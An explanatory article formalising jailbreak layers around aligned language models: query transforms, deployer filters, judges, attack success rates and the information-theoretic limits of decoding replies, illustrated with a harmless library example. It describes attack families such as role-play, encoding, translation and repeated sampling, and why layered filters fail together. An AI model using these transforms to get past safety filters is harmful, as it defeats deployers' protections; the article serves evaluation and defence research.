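# Jailbreak layers around an aligned language model: query transforms, response post-processing and their formal models

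## What is a jailbreak layer, and what is it placed in front of?

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model produce text its developer trained it to withhold. Many jailbreaks are single messages that someone typed by hand. A jailbreak layer automates the work. The attacker states a request in plain words, a program rewrites it, the model answers the rewritten version, and a second program may decode or trim the answer. The model itself doesn't change. "Layer" here means a function that handles text before or after the model, not a layer of a neural network. Companies that run language models also put layers around them, usually to catch the same requests.

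### The aligned model

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That training alone does not teach it to decline harmful requests, so developers add a further stage called safety alignment. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as fine-tuning with curated data and explicit constraints, so that the model recognises and avoids unsafe outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. An aligned model is one that has gone through safety alignment.

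A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request, but real responses don't always fit this definition neatly. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, that a response may open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material, or sound cooperative but be too vague to help anyone.

From the outside, a language model takes in a string and returns a string, so researchers represent it as a mathematical function from text to text. Xin and colleagues define it as a function from sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to sequences of tokens. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a function from prompts to responses. Both definitions simplify a little. Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce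 different responses, and in a conversation the earlier turns are also part of the input. Fixing the random choices and looking at one exchange at a time removes both complications.

The user's message is often only part of the model's input, because an application developer usually puts instructions in front of it that the user never sees. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) represents the aligned output as the model's output when given the developer's prompt joined to the user's text. In a harmless example from the paper, the developer instructs the model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and a user types an English sentence asking for the Hindi translation of "Hello". The aligned output is that whole sentence in Spanish. If the model answers in Hindi, it has followed the user instead of the developer.

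### What counts as a jailbreak

Rao and colleagues would call the Hindi answer a jailbreak, because they define alignment as following the developer's intent. Later definitions are narrower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user, rather than someone who plants text in a web page for the model to read later. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, treat jailbreaks as prompt injections that target a safety policy. Prompt injection is the wider practice of slipping a model instructions that its operator did not want it to follow. Under this narrower definition, which is the useful one for studying refusals,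 the translator example is task hijacking but not a jailbreak.

Both of the later definitions depend on what the attacker intends, so a jailbreak that fails is still a jailbreak. They also involve two texts: the original query, which expresses the attacker's actual request and which the model refuses, and the text the attacker submits in its place. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) likewise describes the attacker as turning a refused prompt into a second prompt whose output falls among the unsafe responses.

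### Weights, prompts and layers

An attacker has more than one way past a refusal, and people often run the methods together.

The most direct attack is to change the model's weights. Anyone who can download a model, or fine-tune it through a service, can train away its refusals. NIST calls the necessary capability "model control" and the attack "fine-tuning circumvention". The result is a different model that may answer the original query unchanged, so no layer is needed. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning by the attacker from their study, and both MLCommons papers exclude attacks on training.

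Writing a prompt by hand does not change the model's weights. The attacker rewords one request until the model complies or the attacker gives up. The resulting prompt is specific to that request, so the attacker has to start again for a second request.

A layer also leaves the weights alone, but it accepts any query. Replacing the specific request in a successful handwritten prompt with a blank can be enough to turn the prompt into a function with one argument, though whether it works on other requests has to be tested. Maple and colleagues built their taxonomy around reusable classes of attack, not individual handcrafted prompts. The later benchmark illustrates this reuse with twelve attacks and a common pool of 264 original queries. A layer can be much more complex than a search-and-replace, since one of those attacks used a small language model to generate its prompts.

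Some layers keep the query's text and add material around it, while others reword it. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) notes that jailbreaks of both sorts often change the form of a prompt but preserve the request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which tests a defence, similarly divides its twelve template attacks into six "wrapper" attacks and six "re-writer" attacks. A defence that looks for suspicious phrases can still find the original ones in a wrapped query, but a reworded query may no longer contain any.

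### Black-box access

A layer needs very little access to the model. In the strictest sense, black-box access means that the attacker can only send text and read the text that comes back. *Addition by Subtraction* also counts attackers as black-box if they can see the model's word probabilities, and NIST notes that some services let users adjust the randomness of the output or favour particular words. White-box attackers have the weights and can compute directly how a change in the input would shift the output. NIST uses "gray-box" for access between these two.

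Attackers with black-box access can differ greatly in strength. Xu and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to read each refusal, revise the prompt, try again, and practise on a stand-in model. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker sends one prompt and observes one response. Success rates from the two settings are not comparable, even though both are labelled "black-box".

Running a layer can also take less access than designing it. NIST describes universal triggers, which are strings that attackers compute using models with public weights and that then work on closed models. Finding such a string takes white-box access to some model, but anyone who can send text to a closed model can then use it there.

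A black-box attacker also cannot see what is behind the text box. It might be the aligned model alone, or the model with hidden instructions, a classifier that checks every message, and another that checks every answer. The attacker's layer therefore sits in front of an interface, which may have more than the aligned model behind it. Maple and colleagues make no assumption about what is behind the interface, and their benchmark can test a bare model or a larger system. They predict that systems with added safeguards will resist attacks better than bare models, and that those safeguards will work better still around a more resilient model, but all eight systems in the first release were models with public weights.

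### Who owns a layer

The deployer is whoever runs the model for users, which may or may not be the company that trained it. Xu and colleagues sort deployers' defences by where they act. Some screen the query before it reaches the model, and others check or revise the answer before it reaches the user. Both kinds are layers, and so are safety instructions in the hidden system prompt, since they amount to a function that adds fixed text to the query. Fine-tuning does not count, because it changes the model's weights, and neither does intervening while the model generates its answer, because that happens inside the model's processing.

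A deployer who rents a model may have no more access to its internals than the attacker has. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a black-box defender, who sees only inputs and outputs and can alter either. The deployer's tools can also resemble the attacker's. One option NIST lists for deployers is to wrap the user's message in markup tags so that the model can distinguish it from the system's instructions. Like some jailbreaks, this is a text-to-text function that adds a wrapper to a query.

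When both the attacker and the deployer have layers, what each party controls determines the order. The attacker rewrites the query, the deployer checks it, the model answers, the deployer checks the answer, and the attacker processes the returned text. The deployer's input check therefore receives only the rewritten query, so a classifier that catches every plainly worded request may still miss the same request in another form.

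Informally, "filter" can refer to either the attacker's or the deployer's functions, since both sit in the same places and map text to text. Xin and colleagues use the word only for the deployer's functions, as do Xu and colleagues with their "pre-filter" and "post-filter", which is clearer. An input filter is the deployer's check on the submitted query, and an output filter is the deployer's check on the answer. Either may pass the text, change it or block it. The attacker uses a query transform to rewrite the original query and response post-processing to work on the text that comes back.

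### The judge

The judge is the person or program that reads a response and decides whether the attack worked, meaning that the response fulfils the original query in a harmful way. The judge is part of the researcher's test and does not protect the system. In large studies it is usually another language model, whose decisions researchers may check against those of human raters.

In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge receives the response and the original query. They withhold the rewritten query because rewriting may have changed its surface form so much that a judge could no longer match the response to the intent behind the query. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* instead gives its judge the jailbreak prompt and the response, then checks whether the judge reports a refusal.

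A judge that checks only for refusal can count a failed attack as a success, because a model may answer a disguised question with nonsense that is no use to the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that scores how much useful information the response gives about the forbidden request, and found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Under the instructions printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), this judge marks whether the response explicitly refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each on a scale from one to five. When in doubt, it must give the higher score, so even this stricter test is somewhat biased towards the attacker.

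### Families of query transform

Four broad families cover most of the query transforms that come up in the literature.

- **Role-play and templates** set the query inside a persona, a fictional scene or a ready-made script.
- **Paraphrase** keeps the meaning and changes the wording, the sentence structure or sometimes only the spelling.
- **Encoding** replaces ordinary writing with another representation that the model can still interpret.
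- **Structured wrappers** place the query inside a data format or a similar rigid layout, so that it no longer reads as a request in prose.

The term "wrapper" can confuse readers who compare papers, because the "wrapper" attacks in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* include role-play scripts.

Published taxonomies group attacks differently. Maple and colleagues group them strictly by how they manipulate the prompt, including one family for encoding and structured wrappers and another for the arrangement of pieces within a prompt. Xu and colleagues have seven types, some of which describe how the attacker arrived at the text, for instance with the help of a second language model, rather than the text itself. A deployer's filter receives only the text, so Maple and colleagues' approach is more useful for placing an attack in the pipeline.

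Jailbreaks that combine techniques are harder to classify. The MLCommons taxonomy assigns each attack to exactly one category by its dominant mechanism, and sets aside prompts that mix several techniques when none is clearly dominant. Yet *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a jailbreak as usually assembled from several techniques, with a "core strategy" that carries the harmful request and "augmentations" that strengthen the attack without carrying it. If that is right, a one-category rule leaves out some of what attackers do. Treating each technique as a function avoids this problem, because a query transform returns text that a second transform can take as input.

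## How is the whole pipeline written as a composition of functions?

Every layer takes in text and returns text, so researchers can write a pipeline as a chain of functions in which each output becomes the next input. The expression f(g(x)) means "apply g to x, then apply f to the result". This notation makes it easier than prose does to track which text each layer receives.

Suppose a library runs a reading assistant that is instructed not to reveal how novels end. The attacker is a user who wants to know the ending of a novel, and the original query is "How does this novel end?"

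### The model and the query transform

M is the aligned model and q is the original query. M(q) is the model's response to that query, which in the library is a refusal. The attacker picks a query transform T and submits T(q), so the response becomes M(T(q)). Xu and colleagues write the pipeline only up to this point, with T as a function from prompts to prompts. In the library, T might translate the question into French, and the model might answer in French.

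*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and allows T to be the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The plain query then counts as the simplest possible attack, and a tester can score it on the same scale as the others. The paper also separates a transform from the method that produced it. It defines a jailbreaking method as a function that takes a system to practise on, a set of practice prompts and a practice judge, and returns a set of transforms. M(T(q)) includes only what the attacker finally submits, so two attacks with the same formula can require very different amounts of preparation.

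Chouldechova and colleagues use the symbol φ for the model's settings: the system prompt, the limit on response length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They count tampering with φ as another way to jailbreak a system. T acts only on the query and cannot express that kind of attack, so the formula assumes that φ stays fixed. The library's rule about endings can be counted as part of φ or as one of the deployer's layers, but not both.

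### Response post-processing

The attacker may also apply a function R to the answer, which makes the whole pipeline R(M(T(q))). In the library, R translates the French answer back into English.

Xu and colleagues' formula stops at the model's response. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal basis for the extra step. It considers a user who tells the model to apply an invertible transformation g to its answer, meaning that a second function, g⁻¹, can recover the original text exactly. If the model would have written y, it now outputs g(y), and a user who knows the inverse computes g⁻¹(g(y)) = y. The paper treats the inverse as something the user knows, not as a stage in a pipeline, but g⁻¹ is a function on strings, so it can serve as R.

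R does not have to be an exact inverse. One attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and ran the answers through machine translation, which can lose or distort meaning. R may also trim the text, or choose among several answers, in which case it takes a list of strings. If the attacker leaves the answer unchanged, R is the identity.

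Sometimes the evaluator, not the attacker, decodes the answer. In the grading procedure of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model writes instructions for decoding an answer that may be encoded, and the text is then decoded under a rule against adding or correcting anything. The composition is the same as when the attacker decodes, but the resulting success rate has a slightly different meaning because it counts harmful content even if the attacker has not shown that they could recover it.

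### The deployer's filters and the blocking value

Xin and colleagues supply the deployer's half. They begin with a binary check that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for anything else. From it they build a filter that returns safe text unchanged and returns ⊥ for harmful text. The symbol ⊥, pronounced "bottom", stands for the absence of a result. Their pipeline is

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is whatever prompt arrives. They use one name for both filters. Since a deployer may well run different checks on queries and answers, it helps to call them F_in and F_out. Putting T(q) in place of P, and applying R to whatever comes out, gives the complete chain:

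R(F_out(M(F_in(T(q)))))

The whole expression does not appear in any of these papers. It combines the transform from Xu and colleagues, the two filters from Xin and colleagues, and a response step of the kind Glukhov and colleagues' argument requires.

The chain needs one more rule to be well defined, because M accepts only strings and the blocking value ⊥ is not a string. The natural rule is that ⊥ passes through every later stage unchanged, so M(⊥) = ⊥, F_out(⊥) = ⊥ and R(⊥) = ⊥. In a running system, this means that the deployer never calls the model on a blocked query.

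Other papers use a string as the blocking value. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, use the empty string as their example. Glukhov and colleagues have the filter substitute a permitted string, such as "I am unable to answer". Both choices keep every function string-to-string, but they discard information. A stock refusal from a filter can look just like a refusal from the model. A deployer may want that, but a researcher trying to work out which layer stopped an attack will prefer ⊥.

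So far F_out has received only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes an "exchange classifier", which assesses the output in the context of its input. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) likewise defines a guard as a function F(u, w) of a prompt u and an output w, which returns 1 to block and 0 to pass. If p = F_in(T(q)) is the prompt that reaches the model, the deployer with such a filter computes F_out(p, M(p)). Both the model and the output filter now receive p, but the filter still never receives q.

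Researchers disagree about whether the output filter should receive the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues left it out of their output filter's input because a query written to get past the input check might also get past a second check that reads the same query. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues for including the prompt, because metaphors and coded language can look innocent in an answer read alone and are easier to recognise beside the question that asked for them. These concerns apply to different attacks, so the notation does not determine which design is better.

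### When order matters

Swapping some layers doesn't change the result. Suppose two input filters each return either the text unchanged or ⊥. Whichever runs first, the text gets through only if both pass it, so F₁(F₂(x)) = F₂(F₁(x)). The order may still affect how much compute the pipeline uses, since running the lighter filter first saves calls to the heavier one.

The order of the layers matters once a layer edits the text. For example, the library might add a spelling corrector and a filter that blocks any query containing the word "ending". A user types "endnig". If the corrector runs first, the filter receives "ending" and blocks the query. If the filter runs first, the misspelt query passes, and the corrector then sends the corrected query to the model.

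Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, assembled seven safeguards in a fixed order. Two checks on the prompt's surface that take little compute came first, followed by two probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activity) and a separate guard model. The components that affect generation came last: a safety-oriented system prompt, and a layer that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. A flag from any one safeguard was enough to trigger a block. They describe the same seven components in another order as "a different system", and warn that an estimate from one ordering does not transfer to another.

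### Pipelines as maps from systems to systems

Voting layers and retries do not fit easily into the chain, because both call the model more than once and the chain has only one M. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models and a safeguard called Guard that sits between the user and the model. When an answer fails a check, Guard can send the model a repair prompt, check the revised answer and return that instead. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a deployed system may behave quite differently from its model tested alone, because guardrails can block, rewrite or trigger retries.

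McKenzie and colleagues give a definition that covers all of this. They call any function from strings to strings a system, and they define a defence pipeline as a function that takes one system and returns another. If m is the bare model and D is the pipeline, D(m) is the protected model, and D(m)(x) is its response to the prompt x. The definition doesn't limit how often D may call m, so D can skip the model for a blocked query, or call it four times and vote on the responses.

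The paper's own pipeline is a simple special case. An input classifier scores the query from 0 to 1, an output classifier does the same for the response, and each has a threshold. If both scores fall below their thresholds, D(m)(x) = m(x). Otherwise the pipeline rejects the exchange.

The protected model has the same type as the bare one, so a deployer can wrap it again. For example, a company that rents a model through an already filtered service and adds its own checks creates D₂(D₁(m)). McKenzie and colleagues define the map for defences, but a map of the same type can describe the attacker's side. Let A be the attacker's wrapper, with A(s)(q) = R(s(T(q))) for any system s. The complete pipeline is then A(D(M)), applied to q. A more elaborate A could call s repeatedly and choose each new prompt after reading the last reply, which a fixed T cannot do because it depends on q alone.

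### Random layers

The chain so far treats the model's random choices as fixed. Amer and colleagues make them an explicit second input by writing the generator as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is a seed that stands for all the random choices. Varying r gives the set of outputs the prompt can produce.

Other layers can also take seeds. Alotaibi and Ahmed's voting layer alters characters at random, and a query transform that uses another language model to paraphrase the query may produce a different paraphrase each time. If any part of the chain is random, an attack on a particular query has a probability of success instead of a fixed outcome.

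Switching off the random choice of words does not quite make the response a function of the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token. Each prompt was byte for byte the same as before, yet 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. Typically the two versions agreed for several hundred characters and then continued in different, equally coherent ways. When two candidate tokens were almost tied, which one the model chose depended on tiny arithmetic differences caused by how the computer had grouped the requests. So in practice r includes conditions that neither the attacker nor the tester chose.

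### The success condition

Let S be the deployed system, so that S(x) = F_out(M(F_in(x))) in the simple case. Let J be the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attack succeeds on q when

J(q, R(S(T(q)))) = 1

with J(q, ⊥) = 0, since a blocked exchange gives the attacker nothing.

Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the input filter does not flag the prompt, the output filter does not flag the response, and the judge finds that the final text serves the harmful goal. For filters that only pass or block, this three-part condition agrees with the single condition above. The two can differ when a filter edits text. Suppose the input filter flags a query and removes a phrase, and the model gives a harmful answer to the remainder. The attack fails the three-part condition because the filter raised a flag, but it meets the single condition, which better reflects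 what the attacker obtained.

The query appears twice in the formula, once inside T and once on its own as the judge's first argument. The judge needs the original query because T can change what is being asked. Suppose T turns "How does this novel end?" into "How does this novel begin?" and the assistant answers the new question fully. A judge that compared the answer with the rewritten question would give the transform a perfect score, even though the answer is useless for the original question. McKenzie and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, therefore score responses against the original query.

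Real attacks produce the same kind of miss. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reviewed 50 selected responses from one model to translated requests, and 31 of them merely translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. Such a response contains no refusal, and a judge without the original English request could easily misclassify it as cooperation.

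### Attack success rate as an expectation

The attack success rate extends the condition from one query to many. Suppose that queries come from some distribution, meaning a rule for how often each kind of request turns up. Then

ASR = E[J(q, R(S(T(q))))]

where E, the expectation, is the average over queries and over every random choice in the pipeline. Since J is always 0 or 1, the average equals the probability that the attack succeeds on a query drawn at random.

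Nobody can compute this probability directly, so a tester runs the attack on a finite set of queries and reports the fraction that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true probability, the "estimand", from the reported fraction, the "estimate". The test queries stand in for the distribution, and J stands in for an ideal judge who applies the success criterion without error. Real judges make errors, which carry over into the estimate.

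The name is also a little misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the usual figure is the fraction of goals achieved, not the fraction of attacks that worked. The two are equal if the attacker makes one attempt per query, but they can differ greatly if the attacker may try K times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example with p = 0.01, where making 90 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to about 60%, while the chance for each attempt stays at 1%.

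An average single-attempt success rate is not enough to predict the result of repeated attempts, because the result also depends on how success varies across queries. Suppose there are two queries. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on both, the expected success rate after ten attempts per query is about 65%. If the probabilities are 0 and 0.2, the single-attempt average is still 0.1, but the expected rate after ten attempts is only about 45%, because attempts on the first query never succeed.

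Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in Meta's open model Llama 2. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more queries went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A success rate should therefore be reported with its K. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method could choose from 392 responses per query and the other had only one.

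### h4rm3l, a language for query transforms

So far T has been a single symbol. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) builds it from smaller functions. The paper introduces a domain-specific language, a programming language made for one kind of job, in which every program is a query transform. The building blocks, called primitives, are functions that take a string and return a string, and each has parameters, such as the target language for a translation. The primitives cover role-play, paraphrase, encoding and fixed templates, and a program applies several of them in sequence.

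String-to-string functions are closed under composition, so if T₁ and T₂ are query transforms, their composition T₂(T₁(q)) is one too, and the success formula applies to it unchanged. A small library of transforms can therefore describe many attacks. Ten primitives, with repeats allowed, give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences of up to three steps, not counting variations in their parameters.

Closure guarantees only that the combination is a valid transform, not that the result preserves the question or gets an answer. The order of the steps matters as much for the attacker as for the deployer. In the library, translating the question into French and then adding an English introduction gives a bilingual prompt, while adding the introduction before translating gives a prompt entirely in French.

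Doumbouya and colleagues define the success rate of a program p on a language model LM as

ASR(p) = E[H(x, LM(p(x)))]

where x is a harmful request and H decides whether the response is harmful. Their x, p and H correspond to q, T and J. H receives the original request, and it counts a response as harmful only if the harmful information is clearly on topic for that request. Irrelevant answers count as failures.

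The formula has no response step R, so H receives whatever the model returned. If a program makes the model answer in an unusual form, H has to interpret that form. Defining a new judge, H′(x, y) = H(x, R(y)), fixes this formally, but it hides part of the attack inside the judge, and a change to R would look like a change of judge.

Doumbouya and colleagues claim that their language includes all string transformations and therefore all black-box attacks. This holds for attacks that consist of one rewritten message. But the formula calls the model once and then stops, so it leaves out attacks that process the model's answer or whose second message depends on the first reply.

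### Ten questions about novels

Suppose the attacker in the library has ten questions, each about the ending of a different novel. T translates them into French, and R translates any answers back. A tester first tries the French questions on the model without its filters, then checks what the filters would have done.

| Stage | Questions still in play |
|---|---|
| The attacker submits the rewritten questions | 10 |
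| The model answers instead of refusing | 6 |
| The input filter passes the question | 3 |
| The output filter passes the answer | 2 |
| The judge finds the ending the attacker asked for | 1 |

The model answers six questions. The input filter would have stopped three of them, and the output filter stops one of the remaining three answers, so two answers reach the attacker. One gives the ending. The other only translates the question back into English, so the judge rejects it. The attack success rate is 1 in 10.

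A tester who ignored the filters and checked only for refusals would have reported 6 in 10 for the same attack. Finding the bare model's true rate would require applying the judge to all six answers. The table shows the verdict for only two of them, one success and one miss, so the true rate is between 1 and 5 in 10.

The stage fractions multiply to the overall fraction, 6/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/10, because each is measured only on the questions that survived the stage before it. A tester who measured the filters separately and multiplied the results could get a wrong answer. Suppose that the output filter, tried on all six answers, would also have stopped the three whose questions the input filter caught. Alone, the input filter passes 1/2 of the six and the output filter passes 1/3. The product is 1/6, or one answer in six, but two of the six actually get past both filters.

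Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact correction. If two layers pass fractions p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when the layers fail independently and positive when they tend to fail on the same inputs. In the library ρ is about 0.71, which raises the predicted 1/6 to the observed 1/3. The equation requires both layers to face the same input, so it no longer applies once an earlier layer changes the text that a later one receives. For an assembled stack, Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude, separate measurements of the layers do not predict the result in either direction, and the tester has to attack the whole pipeline.

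## How does a query transform differ from response post-processing?

A query transform T runs before the model responds. It receives the original query, and its output becomes the system's input. It can therefore affect whether the model refuses, what the answer contains and what language the answer is in. Response post-processing R runs after the model has finished and can change only the returned text. If that text is a refusal, R can translate or shorten it but cannot recover an answer from it, because it contains none.

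The deployer can check the submitted query but never observes R, which runs on the attacker's own computer, perhaps weeks later.

Information theory makes the difference between them exact. It also identifies the cases in which post-processing can do more than one would expect.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Suppose the library's reading assistant can identify the murderer, C, in a mystery with four suspects, and a user wants to know who it is. Before asking, the user considers all four equally likely. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ n for n equally likely possibilities. Here H(C) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the user needs two yes-or-no questions to identify the murderer.

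Let Z be the text that the assistant returns. The mutual information between C and Z is the average amount by which reading Z reduces the user's uncertainty about C:

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

where H(C | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading Z.

Now suppose the assistant refuses 90% of the time and otherwise names the murderer correctly. A refusal leaves all 2 bits of uncertainty, and a correct answer leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 bits, so the assistant conveys 0.2 bits. If the user finds a query transform that cuts refusals to 50%, the average remaining uncertainty falls to 1 bit and the assistant conveys 1 bit, five times as much as before.

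This calculation assumes that the assistant refuses equally often whoever the murderer is. If it instead named the murderer when it was the cook, the gardener or the doctor, and refused only when it was the butler, a refusal would identify the butler, and every reply would convey the full 2 bits.

### The data processing inequality

R works from Z, so anything its result reveals about the murderer must come from Z. Information theorists write this as C → Z → R(Z) and call it a Markov chain, which means that once Z is fixed, C has no further influence on R(Z). The data processing inequality holds for every such chain:

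I(C; R(Z)) ≤ I(C; Z)

Xie writes in *Lecture 4*, slides from a Duke University course, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the inequality in two steps. Anyone who has Z can compute R(Z), so adding R(Z) to Z gives no new information, and H(C | Z) = H(C | Z, R(Z)). Discarding Z cannot reduce the uncertainty, so H(C | Z, R(Z)) ≤ H(C | R(Z)). Together these give H(C | Z) ≤ H(C | R(Z)), and subtracting each side from H(C) gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when R keeps everything in Z that bears on C, as when it translates an answer faithfully or trims a long one down to the murderer's name. The inequality also holds if R makes random choices, as long as those choices are unrelated to the murderer.

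The assistant that refuses 90% of the time therefore conveys at most 0.2 bits, whatever the user does to its replies. The query transform can exceed this limit because it replaces Z with the reply to a different prompt. But T is also limited, because no reply can convey more about the murderer than the model has learned. If the novel was missing from the assistant's training data and nobody has supplied it since, rewording the question will not extract the ending.

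The success rate can rise while the number of bits falls. Suppose R replaces every refusal with a random guess among the four suspects. The output then gives the right name 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the time, and a judge that checks only the name would measure a success rate more than three times as high as before. The information falls from 0.2 bits to about 0.02 because the user can no longer tell a real answer from a guess.

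### Knowledge from elsewhere

The inequality fails if R has another source of information that bears on C. Tulsiani's notes give an example with two independent coin tosses. Learning one toss gives no information about the other, but it reveals the other completely to someone who already knows whether the two match.

In the library, suppose only the cook and the gardener remain as suspects, and the illustrator tossed a coin to decide which of them to put on the book's cover. The assistant will say only whether the murderer is on the cover. Someone who has never seen the book learns 0 bits about the murderer from this reply, while a user who has the book learns 1 bit, which is enough to identify the murderer.

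Let K be whatever the attacker knows from elsewhere. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into two parts:

I(C; K, Z) = I(C; K) + I(C; Z | K)

I(C; K) is the information the attacker already had, and I(C; Z | K) is what the model added. In the cover example these are 0 and 1. With four suspects again, suppose R is a second language model that can already identify the murderer. The attacker then starts with 2 bits and the reading assistant adds none, even though the final text always names the murderer. A tester who counted this as a successful jailbreak of the assistant would be attributing to the assistant information that came from R.

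Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, build this baseline into their measure of harm. They compare the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange, and compute

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first rise count a hundred times as much. In the four-suspect example, a correct answer raises the user's probability from 0.25 to 1 and scores 2 bits, while a refusal scores 0. The assistant that refuses 90% of the time again averages 0.2 bits. If the user becomes confident of a wrong name, mutual information computed from the user's beliefs would count that as a leak. This measure does not, because the deployer has no reason to prevent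 it.

### Why decoding still helps

Attackers use R, even though it cannot add information, because it can put a reply into a form they understand. Mutual information does not measure this benefit because its definition ignores limits on the reader's ability. For example, a reply in French that identifies the murderer counts as equally informative whether or not the user can read French.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) discusses the extreme case of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with any fact as the original message, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an ordinary reader. The paper therefore defines predictive V-information, which counts only what a reader can use when limited to a given family V of prediction methods. By this measure, decryption raises the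 information from roughly zero to a useful amount.

They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, argues that there is no violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. Both descriptions are defensible, because the inequality always holds for ordinary mutual information but can fail for V-information.

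The post-processing step R can turn a failed attack into a successful one without adding any information. For example, if the model answers in French, an attacker who can't read French can use the answer only after R translates it.

### Asking for an encoded answer, and decoding it

Attacks that use translation or encoding can involve three separate steps, which are easy to merge in an informal description.

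| Step | In the library | What does the work | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the query | Translate the question into French | The attacker's program, before submission | T |
| Request an answer in another form | Add "Reply in French" to the question | The model, while it answers | T |
| Convert the answer back | Translate the reply into English | The attacker's program, after the reply | R |

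*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) defines these steps separately. Its encodings are invertible functions f, like the g in *LLM Censorship*, except that the recovered text may differ in small details such as capitalization. An attack "targets the intent" when the attacker's program transforms the request. It "targets the response" when the attacker asks the model, in the prompt, to give its answer already transformed. The request and response can use different functions, and either can stay plain. For example, a user might ask in French for an answer in English, or the reverse.

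The "target the response" instruction belongs to T, although it sounds like post-processing, because it is part of the submitted prompt and changes what the model writes. Only applying f⁻¹ to the returned text belongs to R.

The query transform T and the response post-processing R are coupled because R has to undo whatever T specifies. If T specifies French, an R that translates from German is useless. If T specifies f₁ and then f₂, R has to undo f₂ and then f₁, which is how Huang defines the inverse of a composition. A tester who changes the form that T specifies also has to change R, and the resulting success rate measures T and R together.

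An exact inverse guarantees less for responses than for queries. A program encodes the query and applies f exactly, but the model encodes its own answer and can make mistakes, in which case f⁻¹ may return garbled text. The model may also refuse in plain English. A decoder that expects another form will then turn the refusal into nonsense, and a judge that looks only for refusals may miss it. Testers can guard against this by keeping the raw reply alongside the decoded one.

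Converting a reply counts as post-processing only if it happens outside the model. If the user sends a French reply back to the assistant and asks for an English version, that request is a second query. It goes through the deployer's filters again, and the new reply may contain information that the first one lacked.

### Choosing among several answers

R can also select from a list of replies. The selection is post-processing, since it doesn't change what the model wrote, but the attacker has to make more queries to produce the list. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

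The data processing inequality still applies, with the whole list in place of Z. The additional information comes from the additional queries. Suppose a user asks for the murderer's name 20 times, and the assistant refuses each time independently with probability 90%. All 20 replies are refusals with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Otherwise the list contains the answer, so on average it conveys about 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 bits, and no method of selecting from the list can extract more than that.

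*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses the chain rule to limit how much information repeating a query can reveal. N independent replies to the same query can convey at most N times as much information as one reply. Here the limit is 20 × 0.2 = 4 bits. The true figure is well below that because there are only 2 bits to learn, and a second correct answer repeats the first.

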